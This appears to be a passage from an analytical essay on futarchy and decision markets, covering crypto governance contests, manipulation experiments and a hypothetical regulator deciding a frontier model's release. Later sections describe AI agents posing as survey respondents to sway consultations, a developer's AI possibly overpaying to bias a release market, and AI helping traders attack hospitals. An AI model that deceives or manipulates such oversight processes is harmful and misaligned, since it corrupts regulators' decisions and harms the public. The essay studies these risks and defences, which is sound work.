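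Optimism partly blames play money, since nobody lost anything by forecasting too high. However, in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, Emile Servan-Schreiber (2026) says an experiment he ran more than 20 years ago disproved the idea that such markets need real money. The starting price may have mattered more. Every project began with a forecast of $50 million, and the top ten finished between $37 million and $59 million, so trading didn't move them very far.

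Forecasters also had reasons to trade that were unrelated to accuracy. Participants on Optimism's forum complained that teams could easily organise support for their own project. One participant, who started with only 100 play tokens, was surprised by how far a single trade could move the price, and hesitated to sell because selling would have changed the top five.

A member of the Grants Council objected to the comparison because the council, which normally examines detailed plans, had received only a list of names, with no details of what the projects would do with the money. The member, who had left some voting slots blank, called the council "a poor control group" and suggested comparing the market with a random selection instead. Optimism replied that it had advised the council to run its usual application process, and that the council had been free to do so. Either way, the contest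 didn't compare the market with the council at its best.

It also didn't establish that the grants caused any growth. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* compared projects just above and just below the cut-off. Deposits in the funded projects appeared to grow more, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysis adjusted for each project's earlier growth. With only 5 funded projects and 17 others, it could easily have missed a real effect. But traders may have chosen projects that were growing anyway. They were encouraged to do so because they were asked to forecast only how much each project would grow with a grant. Hanson's version also needs a price for what would happen without the policy, because the decision depends on the difference between the two prices.

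### The follow-up with real money

Butter, the company that ran Optimism's market, held another contest with the Uniswap Foundation that July. This time forecasters used USDC, a digital currency worth one dollar. Four lending services competed for a $100,000 grant, which went to the one forecast to have the most deposits on Unichain, Uniswap's blockchain (Geer, 2025, *Conditional Funding Markets Launch for Unichain Lending Protocols*). Trading ran from July 7 to 11, and the bets settled a month later. Morpho won (Uniswap, 2025, *Winner of Unichain growth CFM 1*).

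The contest again had no market for what would happen without the grant. For one contestant's application, Kanv estimated in *Unichain growth CFM 1* that deposits at Euler, another of the lenders, would average about $230 million with the grant and $188 million without it. On those figures the grant would add $42 million, but the market ranked contestants by their total deposits, which for Euler meant the full $230 million. A small lender that could double its deposits from $50 million to $100 million, a larger gain, would have had no chance.

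Euler also promised to spend at least $150,000 on rewards for its users before the bets settled, which was more than the grant was worth. The organisers partly wanted this, because they were trying to attract deposits. But it shows how readily contestants will spend money to move a measure, and deposits attracted by a month of rewards may leave when the rewards stop.

The real-money markets attracted little trading. Walsh (2025), in *Uniswap Foundation Ecosystem Update*, reports $70,000 of it. The foundation had set aside $100,000 to subsidise traders and others who supplied money to the markets over two planned rounds, according to Uniswap Foundation's *Lending Protocol Growth Grant distributed via CFMs*. Walsh also reports average deposits of $207 million at Morpho, but lists a further $250,000 for Morpho's lending incentives on the same blockchain, so we can't tell from the deposits what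 the contest's grant achieved. The foundation had planned to award two grants of $400,000 in an August round, but Walsh mentions only the one to Morpho.

### Using the token's own price

Most DAOs that use futarchy measure success by the price of their own token, which avoids the problem of choosing a measure. *Futarchy, Today* (Hajjar, 2024) treats this as a separate branch from contests like Optimism's. Its main example is MetaDAO, an organisation on the Solana blockchain that governs itself this way and runs the same system for other projects. Alea Research notes that MetaDAO's software handles only the betting on beliefs. There is no vote on values because everyone is supposed to want a higher price.

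When someone makes a proposal, the token starts trading in two temporary markets, one that counts if the proposal passes and one that counts if it fails. Suppose Ana deposits $105. She receives $105 to spend only in the pass market and another $105 to spend only in the fail market. She thinks the proposal is good, so she buys 100 tokens at $1.05 in the pass market and leaves her fail-market dollars unspent. If the proposal passes, she owns 100 tokens and her fail-market dollars become worthless. If it fails, her purchase is cancelled and she gets her $105 back.

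The software averages each price over the trading period. In an example from Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana*, a proposal to cut a project's token rewards by 70% passes only if the average price is at least 3% higher in the pass market.

Averaging reduces the effect of a sudden price change at the end, even when the change reflects new information. Delphi Digital's *Markets Will Save the World* points out that early prices count as much as final ones. Suppose the fail price stays at $1.00 for three days, while the pass price is $1.00 for two days and jumps to $1.06 on the third because somebody publishes a convincing analysis. The average pass price is $1.02, so the proposal fails, although by the end traders think it would raise the token's value by 6%.

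An advantage of this version is that nobody has to wait years for an official score. Ana can sell her tokens as soon as the proposal passes, but only for what others will pay, so the price depends on what traders expect of each other as well as on how the decision turns out.

In October 2025, MetaDAO's traders rejected their own team's plan to sell $6 million of new tokens to two venture capital firms at a discount of roughly 30%. The team had about $1.8 million in cash and wanted money to hire, but the sale would have diluted existing holders by 7 to 8%. The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal* reports that more than $878,000 was traded in the decision markets and that the token rose by over 16% after the rejection. The rise suggests investors agreed with the decision, though another successful project on MetaDAO was also pushing the price up. A co-founder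 of one of the two firms later accepted that the discount had been too large.

### Ranger Finance

Ranger Finance, a trading service that sold tokens through MetaDAO in January 2026, was a harder case. Investors offered more than $86 million, and Ranger kept $8 million. That money went into a treasury controlled by token holders, and the team received $250,000 a month, according to Blockworks' *Ranger’s ICO starts today, and MetaDAO eyes a reset*.

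The token soon fell below its sale price of $0.80. SolanaFloor's *RNGR buyback proposal sparks debate* reports that some holders proposed spending $2 million of the treasury on buying back tokens, which critics said would only provide "exit liquidity" for disappointed investors.

On March 3, holders went further and proposed to close the treasury and return the money. They accused the team of presenting projections as actual results before the sale. 0xResearch's *Kraken cracks the Fed* compares the figures:

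| | Claimed | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Trading volume | $5 billion | $2 billion |
| Revenue | $2 million | About $500,000 |

While trading was open, the pass price was about 7% above the fail price, over the required 3%. The proposal passed after three days, and $5.04 million left the treasury and associated trading pools to be distributed to holders, according to an earlier SolanaFloor report.

Supporters said the system had protected investors from a team that hadn't delivered. Critics replied that impatient and poorly informed traders had broken up a young company, and that other founders would now avoid MetaDAO. The founder of Omnipair, another project, argued that under MetaDAO there was still a danger of one side running off with the money, but that founders now faced it instead of investors.

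In May, Ranger shut down and left employees and suppliers unpaid. Its co-founder Barrett Williams partly blamed the liquidation, which had disrupted plans for staffing and supplier contracts. He also blamed delayed funding and losses from the hack of Drift, a trading platform that Ranger used, according to SolanaFloor's *Ranger Finance Winds Down After Delayed Funding, Treasury Liquidation & Drift Exploit*.

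The closure doesn't show who was right. Traders may have recognised a failing company and saved what was left of their money, or they may have caused the failure by taking that money away. Nobody knows what would have happened if Ranger had kept its treasury, and the bets on that outcome were void. The vote also didn't settle whether the accusations were true, because a trader who thought the team was honest could still have bought in the pass market if the cash was worth more than a stake in the business.

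### What token prices can say about public decisions

Ranger's traders answered a fairly narrow question, whether the token would be worth more if holders got their money back. Unpaid wages could affect the answer only by changing the token's value. A decision that moves a dollar from employees to holders raises the token's price as much as one that gives holders a dollar of new wealth.

Hanson regards redistribution as the hardest unsolved problem in futarchy. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he imagines an organisation that measures success by total investment and has received $100 so far. Somebody offers $1 more in return for 60% of the ownership. Traders might well approve the deal because it would raise the total to $101. Measuring success by the price per token would prevent this deal, which would make everyone else's tokens worth much less, but it would not protect people who own no tokens.

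Most people affected by a frontier model are in that position. Suppose the regulator ran the same kind of market on the developer's shares, and the shares traded at $110 if the model went on general release and at $100 if the regulator withheld it. The regulator would learn that investors expect general release to be profitable for the developer. The gap might be just as large if the model mainly helped attackers and left hospitals to pay for the damage.

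If the developer were legally liable for the damage, its share price would reflect some of those costs. But shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so the price would still understate the danger of any disaster large enough to bankrupt the company. It would also leave out most of the benefit to patients, who may value a medicine at far more than they pay for it.

MetaDAO's record shows that people will trade on real decisions, that a market can produce a result within days, and that an organisation can bind itself to that result even when its leaders wanted a different one. It provides little evidence on whether traders could forecast hospital attacks or new medicines. Token holders can also sell and leave if they dislike a decision, an option patients don't have when an attack disables their hospital.

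## When market prices mislead the decision

A decision market could mislead the regulator even with a good measure of success and plenty of traders. Traders might correctly forecast what will happen if the regulator picks an option, but the forecast might be a poor guide to how much the option itself helps. Somebody who profits from the decision might also trade to move the price rather than to win the bet.

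### Two coins

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, discusses a test of the first problem. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight invented it as a thought experiment, and Bolton Bailey turned it into a real market. People bet on two coins:

- Coin A lands heads 60% of the time.
- Coin B is a trick coin that always lands the same way. There is a 59% chance that it always lands heads and a 41% chance that it always lands tails.

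A day before trading ends, the organiser reveals which kind of coin B is. At the end, the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price. Contracts on that coin pay $1 for heads and nothing for tails, and everyone who bet on the other coin gets a refund.

Traders know at the start that A is more likely to land heads, so anyone who had to choose a coin then should choose A. But traders bid a contract on B up to almost $1, far above the price of a contract on A. If B always lands heads, its price will jump after the announcement, the organiser will flip it and the contract will pay $1. If B always lands tails, its price will collapse and the buyer will get a refund.

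This is decision selection bias, the difference between the outcomes that occur when people choose an option and the outcomes that choosing it causes. B does very well whenever the organiser flips it, but only because the organiser never flips it after learning that it is the bad kind.

The prices were right by the time trading ended. Following the final prices produces heads 84% of the time, because the organiser flips coin B when it is certain to land heads and coin A otherwise. The early prices would mislead only someone who acted on them before the announcement.

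Market prices could easily lead a regulator to choose the worse option. Suppose an audit of the frontier model is due while trading is still open. Vetted access would score 61 whatever the audit finds. General release would score 74 after a clean audit and 40 after a bad one, and the two results are equally likely, so its average score is 57. Traders who expect the regulator to read the audit before deciding will pay close to $74 for general release, because they get a refund if a bad audit rules it out. If the regulator saw prices of $74 and $61 and released the model before the audit, it would be choosing an expected score of 57 over 61.

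Dynomight then devised a version in which even the final prices mislead. Each day, the organiser has a 1 in 30 chance of stopping trading and flipping the coin with the higher price, and a 1 in 30 chance of revealing what B is. Either could happen first. In 200 typical runs, the organiser flips B 159 times (100 times before any announcement and 59 times after good news), and B lands heads 118 times. A contract on B is therefore worth about 74 cents, and if trading stops before the announcement, the organiser flips B even though it is the worse coin.

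That loses only one percentage point here, but it could lose much more. By the same arithmetic, a coin B with only a 45% chance of being the good kind would trade at 62 cents and still beat A.

### Hanson's remedies

Hanson accepts that both markets produce biased prices. He argues that in both, traders set prices before new information comes out, and somebody decides afterward, but that this order of events is avoidable. If nothing new can come out between the last trade and the decision, traders no longer have to guess what the decision-maker will learn.

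The regulator should therefore publish the audit well before trading ends and decide immediately afterwards. If it doesn't know when it will have to decide, Hanson suggests opening a market just before each possible date, with "wait" as an extra option.

Hanson would also let people who know what the decision-makers know trade in the market, so that prices include their information. But an official could then bet on a low score under general release and choose general release to make the bet count. Insiders' trades can also give away secrets. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) describes this happening at one of the largest prediction markets. If the developer's employees traded on an unrepaired security flaw, the price might alert attackers. The regulator could more safely publish what it knows, as Hanson also suggests, and bar its staff from trading.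 Neither remedy works well for information too dangerous to publish.

The third remedy is to settle some decisions by coin toss and count bets only in those cases, so that the choice carries no information about the world. Adopting policies at random can do harm, so in *Decision Selection Bias* Hanson suggests randomly rejecting 5% of the proposals that a market approves. He expects this to produce good estimates of what happens without a proposal. That should work for proposals that are almost certain to pass, because most rejections would then be random. But if a proposal has an even chance of passing, only about one rejection in 21 would be random, and the price would barely improve as an estimate.

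Hanson thinks the bias is rare. In his worst-case example, a company's board knows more than traders about how firing the chief executive would affect the share price. Market prices favour keeping the executive, even though the traders' own information supports firing. Most of the other patterns he drew don't cause the problem, but his diagrams can't show how often real decisions resemble the worst case. A decision about whether to release an AI model might resemble it, because the developer and the regulator learn more about the model every week and traders may not.

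### The bronze bull

Critics of futarchy reply that traders can create the bias without an audit or a well-informed official. One of their examples is a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square, a monument to prosperity that would do slightly more harm than good. If traders believe that such projects win market approval only when the economy is strong, contracts conditional on building the bull would take effect mainly in good times, which would make them more valuable.

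Suppose good and bad times are equally likely, and national welfare will be 60 in good times and 40 in bad. The bull lowers welfare by one point either way. The chance of approval is 60% in good times and 40% in bad.

| | Chance of good times | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Market approves the bull | 60% | 51 |
| Market rejects the bull | 40% | 48 |

The bull wins by three points even if every trader knows it does harm. Conversely, the market might reject a useful policy, such as an economic stimulus, because approving it would suggest that a crisis is coming.

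Deciding 5% of the proposals by coin toss hardly helps if all bets still count. The chance of approval in good times falls from 60% to 59.5%, and the bull's lead shrinks from 3 points to 2.8.

Much of this argument holds. Contracts do pay according to whatever accompanies approval, and the arithmetic is correct if approval is more likely in good times. The argument is weaker in explaining why approval and good times would be linked. The critics' mathematical model assumes the link. They argue separately that belief in the link sustains itself, because it lets traders with private information concentrate their money on the bets most likely to count.

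The numbers above don't support that. Suppose Ana learns that bad times are coming, so both contracts are overpriced. Approval contracts are overpriced by 12 points and have a 40% chance of counting, while rejection contracts are overpriced by 8 points and have a 60% chance. She expects to make 4.8 points by selling either one. Selling approval contracts makes rejection more likely, which keeps the pattern going, while selling rejection contracts weakens it. Since the expected profit is the same, she has no financial reason to prefer selling approval contracts.

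The belief also stops mattering once prices reflect what traders know, because nobody then learns anything new about the economy from approval. So the bull example shows what can happen when traders still hold private information as the decision is made, but it doesn't show that this is the normal result. Unfortunately, a market is also most useful when traders hold such information.

Ford may have run into something similar in the mid-2000s, when its employees bet on how much consumers would like possible car features if Ford tested them in its usual market research. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that employees were too optimistic about features trading at low and middling prices. The employees may have assumed that Ford would test a feature only if it had some hidden merit, but ordinary optimism would explain the result just as well.

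A market on whether to release a frontier model would probably be biased towards release. People expect a model to be withheld when somebody has discovered a serious danger, so contracts conditional on withholding would take effect mainly in dangerous situations. Their prices would therefore be too low, even if withholding the model would help.

### Buying the decision

Making bets count only after a coin toss removes the selection bias, but it also lets people influence the decision at little cost, because most bets are refunded. Suppose a government must hire one of two firms, and markets forecast how well each would do. In 1% of cases, a coin toss picks the firm and the bets on that firm count. In the other 99%, everyone gets a refund, and officials hire the firm with the higher price four times out of five.

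The worse firm can keep its price high by buying its own contracts. It then wins the job about 79% of the time, but its bets count only 0.5% of the time. If the job is worth $1 million, the firm gains $792,000 on average, so it could lose up to $158 million when its bets count and still break even on average. The limit falls to about $119 million after allowing for the times when officials, who ignore the price one time in five, would have hired the firm anyway.

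Someone who knows that the other firm is better has little reason to bet on that knowledge. If Ben bets $1 million against the overpriced contracts and would make 10% when the bets count, his expected profit is $500. A savings account at 4% interest would pay him more than that in a week.

One reply is to let Ben stake lottery tickets instead of cash. Each ticket pays $1 if the coin toss makes Ben's bet count and nothing otherwise, so a fair price is half a cent. Ben buys tickets with a face value of $1 million for $5,000 and stakes them. His expected profit is still $500, but that is now a 10% return on the $5,000 he spent.

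This would make correcting prices much more attractive. But the seller has to come up with $1 million whenever the coin toss favors Ben. A seller that covers hundreds of unrelated markets could plan for that, but a regulator that makes two release decisions a year offers few chances to spread the risk. The regulator would also have to be willing to release a frontier model based on a coin toss. Random delays might be acceptable, but they would provide good estimates only of the effects of delay.

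Markets that decide by token price, like MetaDAO's, can be vulnerable without any randomness. Suppose a member asks a DAO to pay their own consulting company $1 million for work nobody needs. The token would be worth $0.98 if the proposal passed and $1.00 if it failed, and the rules require the pass price to be at least 2% above the fail price. So the member offers to buy any number of tokens in the pass market at $1.02, which is 4 cents more than each would be worth.

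| Tokens that others sell | Cost of holding the price | Member's gain if the proposal passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| 25 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| 40 million | $1.6 million | Loss of $600,000 |

If the proposal fails, the member loses only the cost of submitting it.

The attacker needs $10.2 million up front to buy 10 million tokens at $1.02. The attack also offers sellers 4 cents of easy profit on each token, which could lead them to sell far more than 25 million. But a holder who sells gives up the token if the proposal passes, and someone who expects its price to double soon may not do that for 4 cents. Letting people who own no tokens bet on a fall would bring in more sellers.

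Sellers may also stay away because the proposal looks hopeless. According to a comment on *Votes as buy orders*, nobody has a reason to tie up money opposing a proposal that has almost no chance, so such proposals must sometimes succeed. An attacker could exploit this by waiting until just before trading ends.

A company might be able to change the decision without trading, by threatening to withdraw something. Suppose vetted access trades at $61 and general release at $57. The developer announces that unless it gets general release, it will stop supporting the security software that hospitals use. If this lowers the price of vetted access to $56, general release wins. More trading can't correct this, because the prices are accurate. Somebody has to reject threats and vague or one-sided proposals before the market opens, which gives that person considerable power over the result.

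### What happened when people tried

*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) reports the largest experiment on manipulation. Rasooly and Rozzi followed 817 markets on Manifold, a prediction website, covering subjects from elections to AI progress. They placed bets that raised the price by 5 percentage points in some randomly chosen markets and lowered it by 5 points in others, and they left a third group alone.

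| Time after the bets | Gap between the markets pushed up and down |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points |
| 7 days | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

Other traders undid only a quarter of the push in the first week. They undid more of it in markets with many traders (33%) than in markets with few (17%). They also seemed to undo more when another forecasting site covered the same question, probably because people then had something besides the price to go by.

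These markets were small, with 27 traders on average, and ran on a currency that users could only donate to charity. Rasooly and Rozzi also skipped any market that would have cost more than about $2 to move. But when they repeated the experiment in 110 markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars, the results were broadly similar. Pushing a price by 4 points cost them $16 on average.

No important decision depended on these prices, so nobody had much reason to defend them. The attack on MetaDAO is more relevant, although the account comes from one of MetaDAO's founders. According to Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO*, Ben Hawkins proposed to buy $50,000 worth of MetaDAO's tokens below the market price. He then spent $250,000 trying to get the proposal passed, much of it on bids in the pass market at about twice what the token was worth. Others sold to him, expecting to buy back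 at a lower price, and the proposal failed.

"Spent" is probably too strong, since his pass-market purchases didn't count once the proposal failed. The attack was also easy to spot, because a bid at double the value attracts every seller who notices it. A bid only 4 cents too high would look like an honest difference of opinion. The founder admitted that trading was still thin, at $100,000 to $500,000 per market.

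Older research is more reassuring. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) describes laboratory markets that Hanson, Oprea and Porter ran in 2006. Other traders expected the manipulators' biased orders and discounted them, so prices stayed as accurate as before. In Hanson and Oprea's 2009 theoretical model, manipulators can make prices more accurate, because the profit from betting against them gives other traders more reason to become well informed.

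That argument holds only if other traders have enough money and trust their own judgement over the price. Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, simulated a market with one rich trader whose beliefs were wrong. The price moved in proportion to that trader's share of all the money, then recovered. Recovery took longer when the other traders learned slowly or followed the crowd.

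It isn't always obvious who is distorting the price. Smart and colleagues mention a Frenchman who bet $45 million on Donald Trump in 2024 and temporarily raised the market's estimate of Trump's chances. Trump won, so traders who bet against Trump because they thought the Frenchman was a manipulator lost money.

Manipulation can also do damage without moving the price. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan ran an experiment in which managers could use market prices to choose a policy. When manipulators were present, managers underused the information in the prices. Suspecting manipulation led them to choose worse policies even when there was none. A developer that expects an unfavourable price could therefore benefit from spreading rumours that the market is rigged.

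### Moving the outcome instead of the price

Traders can also manipulate the outcome being predicted instead of the market's price. Dai and colleagues found strong evidence of this in a bet that Polymarket introduced in February 2026 on whether Bitcoin's price would rise over a five-minute period. Someone who held contracts on one outcome could buy or sell Bitcoin itself in the last few seconds, moving its price slightly to win the bet.

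After the bet launched, the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each period. Prices then partly reversed within another ten seconds, which suggests that the trades didn't reflect real news. Dai and colleagues found that a side whose price implied at least a 90% chance of winning normally lost only 1% of the time. In the tenth of periods with the most unusual late trading, such a side lost 34% of the time when that trading went against it.

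They identified 821 accounts as likely manipulators. These accounts made $8.2 million in these periods over two months, mostly at the expense of small investors. They chose the accounts based on their profits and couldn't observe intentions, so some of the traders may have been lucky.

In August, Polymarket replaced Bitcoin's price at a single instant with an average price, which soon covered the final 60 seconds. Pushing the price for ten seconds then had only a sixth of the effect. The accounts that Dai and colleagues identified in the 79 days before the change had made $7.4 million in the suspicious periods, but only $8,000 in an equally long period afterwards. Some drop was likely anyway, because the researchers had chosen accounts that did well. But the unusual trading in Bitcoin also largely disappeared, so the change almost certainly worked.

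The regulator should likewise measure hospital shutdowns over the full two years, since a score based only on the final month would be much cheaper to manipulate. Averaging makes an attack more expensive, but the profit from a large enough bet could still cover the cost. If Dev has sold 100,000 vetted access contracts and the regulator chooses vetted access, he makes an extra $100,000 for every point the score falls.

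### What AI traders change

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance. In spring 2025 the gap was 20 points.

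Most questions in these contests are about what will happen, but traders in a decision market have to forecast what would happen under each option. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems were significantly worse at such conditional questions about a year ago. Experts he spoke to in November thought the systems had improved but were still behind the best human forecasters.

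It is even harder to find out whether an AI system can tell the effects of a choice from things that merely accompany it. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are testing this with *Freeciv*, a strategy game. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what changes as a result, which nobody can do with a real release.

AI forecasts are also cheap. One that Alexander tried for *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) cost $8 and took five minutes. A start-up founder told him that the company's system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, another prediction market. Ordinary investors can now use AI traders too. The investing app Public lets its users' agents trade on real-world events, according to Grigera Naón's *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* (2026).

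AI traders should make prices harder to manipulate, because they can watch thousands of small markets that people ignore. But bots already did much of the trading on Manifold during Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment, and the effects of manipulation still lasted for 60 days. Today's AI systems forecast much better than those bots did, but like people, they earn nothing from a correct bet if the exchange cancels it.

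AI traders may also copy one another. In Rasooly and Rozzi's theoretical model, if traders adopt the market price as their own belief, nobody pushes a manipulated price back. Agents that run on the same AI model would also share its mistakes. In Wilson's comparison, a team of all 274 bots did much worse than the team of ten. An attacker might not have to trade, because a convincing fake test report could lead thousands of agents to move the price with their owners' money.

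In a market on releasing a frontier model, the best forecaster might be the developer's own unreleased system, which could have access to test results that nobody else has seen. If the developer traded honestly, prices would become more accurate. In theory, manipulation attracts other traders who profit by correcting the price, but they can do this only if they recognise that the price is wrong. If the developer's system usually has better information than they do, they will be reluctant to bet against it, even when the developer is deliberately overpaying to make general release look like the better option.

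AI could also make it easier for traders to bring about the outcome they have bet on. Dev would once have needed skilled accomplices to attack hospitals and lower the score. A model good at finding software flaws might do much of that work. The regulator could require traders to identify themselves and limit each person's bets to well below what a serious attack would cost, but the limit would also restrict honest traders who want to correct the price.

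A simpler option is to drop the bets. The regulator could ask AI forecasters from several companies, none with a stake in the decision, to estimate the score under each option. It could then use the forecasters' records to decide which of them to keep using. Nobody would make money by changing the outcome, and there would be no refunds to distort the estimates. But an employee who knew about a hidden flaw in the model would have no financial reason to reveal it.

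## Keeping out fake participants and large-scale AI persuasion

Replacing traders with AI forecasters would remove the bets, but people would still have to decide what to forecast and how much risk to accept. Any design the regulator uses for those decisions needs real participants whose views are their own. An attacker can invent participants or change the minds of genuine ones, and AI has made both much easier.

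### What fake participants can now do

The best evidence on fake participants comes from online surveys, because people earn money by filling them in and survey companies have spent years trying to keep cheats out. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI system that answers surveys as an invented person. It was given a new age, income, education and home state each time, kept a record of its earlier answers, and matched its spelling to its supposed education. As an 88-year-old grandmother, it said it had three children but spent no time at their sports events because they were grown up.

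The system made 10 mistakes in 6,000 attempts at the questions researchers use to catch bots and careless people. Some researchers also set tasks that are easy for AI but hard for most people, such as reciting the Constitution, and the system declined 97.7% of those.

One extra sentence of instructions was enough to steer its answers. When Westwood told it never to be negative about China, the share of answers naming China as America's main military rival fell from 86% to 12%. When he told it to favour one party, it still reported the same mix of party loyalties as before, so the sample would have looked balanced. He also examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, with about 1,600 respondents each. Depending on the poll, 10 to 52 fake respondents would have changed which candidate was ahead. The number is small partly because the race was close, but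 attackers also have more reason to target close votes.

Running many fake participants doesn't require a leading model. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) tested three small, freely available models on a survey. The models passed every attention check on its two pages of questions in all 600 runs, which took about three hours in total on a single computer. Information in the web pages' code helped the models, but organisers can hide it.

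Picture puzzles don't offer much protection either. In *Robot Visions*, Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026) report that free AI models passed Google's reCAPTCHA, the most widely used test of this kind, in 92.6% of 500 sessions. Newer tests may do better for a while. *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025) describes one that hides a number in a video, which 181 of 182 people found, in about 11 seconds on average. The test is convenient for people, but nobody knows how long it will stop AI.

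### How common fake participants are

Westwood's critics accept that an AI system can complete a survey, but doubt that this happens often. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, point out that he tested single surveys, whereas a fake participant on a well-run platform also has to build a believable account history without showing signs of coordination. One of them works for Prolific, which supplies survey participants, and another used to advise it.

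Two attempts to count fake participants reached different answers. In one, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) developed tests that separated AI agents from people whose identity they had verified. On seven platforms, between 6% and 41% of participants failed, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. If the tests caught every agent, a 6% failure rate would mean about 4% of participants were AI.

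Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms. They detected agents in 11 to 16% of responses from Amazon's MTurk but in no more than 1% on any other platform, and most of the agents they caught behaved like old-fashioned bots. They concluded that careless and dishonest humans were a bigger problem than agents. Prolific funded the study and built its detection tool, and Westwood objects that outsiders can't test the tool, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* In a trial, the tool made no mistakes on 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. However, a tool that missed 1% of agents would still have about a 28% chance of catching all 125.

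Part of the disagreement may come from real people who have a chatbot write their answers, since they might fail one test for AI and pass another. About a third of participants in one Prolific sample admitted using AI to answer open-ended questions.

The low estimates shouldn't reassure the regulator much. Survey platforms watch the same accounts for months, but a public consultation with an open web link has no account history to check, so it is much closer to the situation Westwood tested. A survey cheat also earns only a few dollars, while a release decision could be worth billions. Even in Optimism's play-money contest, most participants were suspected bots.

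### What the answers give away

A fake participant's answers may look odd only when considered together. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) had AI agents imitate individual respondents to three real surveys. Existing detectors, which look for AI-written text, did little better than chance. But the agents' answers varied less in length than people's, and the agents skipped fewer optional questions. On one survey, the agents typically answered ten optional questions, while people typically answered two.

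A detector that combines such clues caught 27.7% of the agents while wrongly flagging 5% of people. Suppose 40,000 people appear to take part in the regulator's consultation and 1,000 of them are fake. The detector would catch 277 fakes and flag 1,950 real people, so about seven in eight of those flagged would be genuine. Deleting flagged comments on that evidence would be wrong. The flags are more useful for monitoring, because a sudden rise would give the regulator a reason to look more closely.

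Group results can also suggest that some participants are fake. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) found that AI respondents exaggerate the differences between social groups and make some answers look almost universal. But an attacker who knows this can instruct the AI agents to disagree more.

### Proving that each participant is a separate person

Westwood says in Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) that the technology to verify human participation exists and that people need only the will to use it. That is true, but every verification method excludes some people and requires trusting somebody.

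| Check | Whom it tends to exclude | Who must be trusted | What people can still sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attending in person | Carers, shift workers, some disabled people, people who live far away | Staff at the door | Their vote in the room |
| Official identity documents | People without valid documents or afraid of the authorities | The state, and whoever stores the copies | A verified account |
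| Vouching by acquaintances | Newcomers and isolated people | Existing members | An account that friends honestly vouched for |
| Biometric scan | People who can't be scanned, live far from a scanner or refuse | The scanner's maker and operators | An account opened with their own body |
| Personhood credential | Whoever the issuer's own check excludes | The issuer | The use of their credential |

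Requiring people to attend in person is the strongest check and usually the most expensive. It works because an AI agent can't attend and a person can't be in two places at once. Organisers don't need to collect names. If everyone attends at the same time, staff can mark each person's hand at the door and give them one anonymous voting token. Two towns could do this together, as long as nobody has time to travel between them.

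Checking documents is cheaper and works online. CloudResearch, another survey company, requires a government document and a matching selfie, and argues that attackers would need stolen identities or compromised accounts to get through. AI makes it easier to fake a photograph of a document, so reading the digitally signed chip in a passport is safer.

Stricter checks aren't always more accurate. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) tried three ways to screen 11,114 American survey respondents. Matching them to voter records increased the error because it removed genuine people. Verasight's *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025) describes a survey panel that requires an American carrier's phone number, a match with public records and a stable location. Somebody who has just arrived in the country or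 has no fixed home might fail all three.

With vouching, members confirm that they know a newcomer and that the person has only one account. An attacker can create 10,000 fakes that all vouch for each other, but they will have few links to the rest of the network. Software can limit how many accounts it accepts through those links, so the attacker gains more by fooling more real members than by creating more fakes. AI weakens this defence if people will vouch for someone they know only online, because an AI agent can keep up hundreds of friendly conversations for months.

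The best-known biometric scheme, World, scans people's irises and compares each scan with all the previous ones. It can therefore detect repeat enrolment without asking for names. But people can't replace their irises if the data leaks, and the operator could enrol people who don't exist unless others can inspect its devices.

Personhood credentials are meant to let people prove they are real without showing identity documents to every site they use. *Personhood Credentials*, a 2024 paper co-written by Zoë Hitzig, one of the inventors of quadratic funding, sets out the idea. Suppose Ana shows her passport to an issuer, which gives her one digital credential. When she joins the regulator's consultation, her phone proves that she holds a valid credential without revealing which one. The regulator sees the same code each time Ana visits, so she can't join twice. Other websites see different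 codes, so they can't combine their records to track her.

The credential is only as reliable as the issuer's original check. If the regulator accepts three issuers that don't compare records, Ana might also be able to join three times. DAOs are less able to keep out fake participants, since an ordinary blockchain account doesn't reveal whether a person or an AI agent controls it. *Toward Web 4.0* found that only 2 of 13 proposed Ethereum standards for AI agents had become final.

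### Real people with rented accounts

These checks can establish that Ben is one real person, but not that the vote cast from his account is his own. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes Facebook posts in which people buy and sell MTurk worker accounts. When researchers investigated accounts that looked like bots, they found that most belonged to people in other countries. For example, they called a pictured eggplant a "brinjal", as people do in India.

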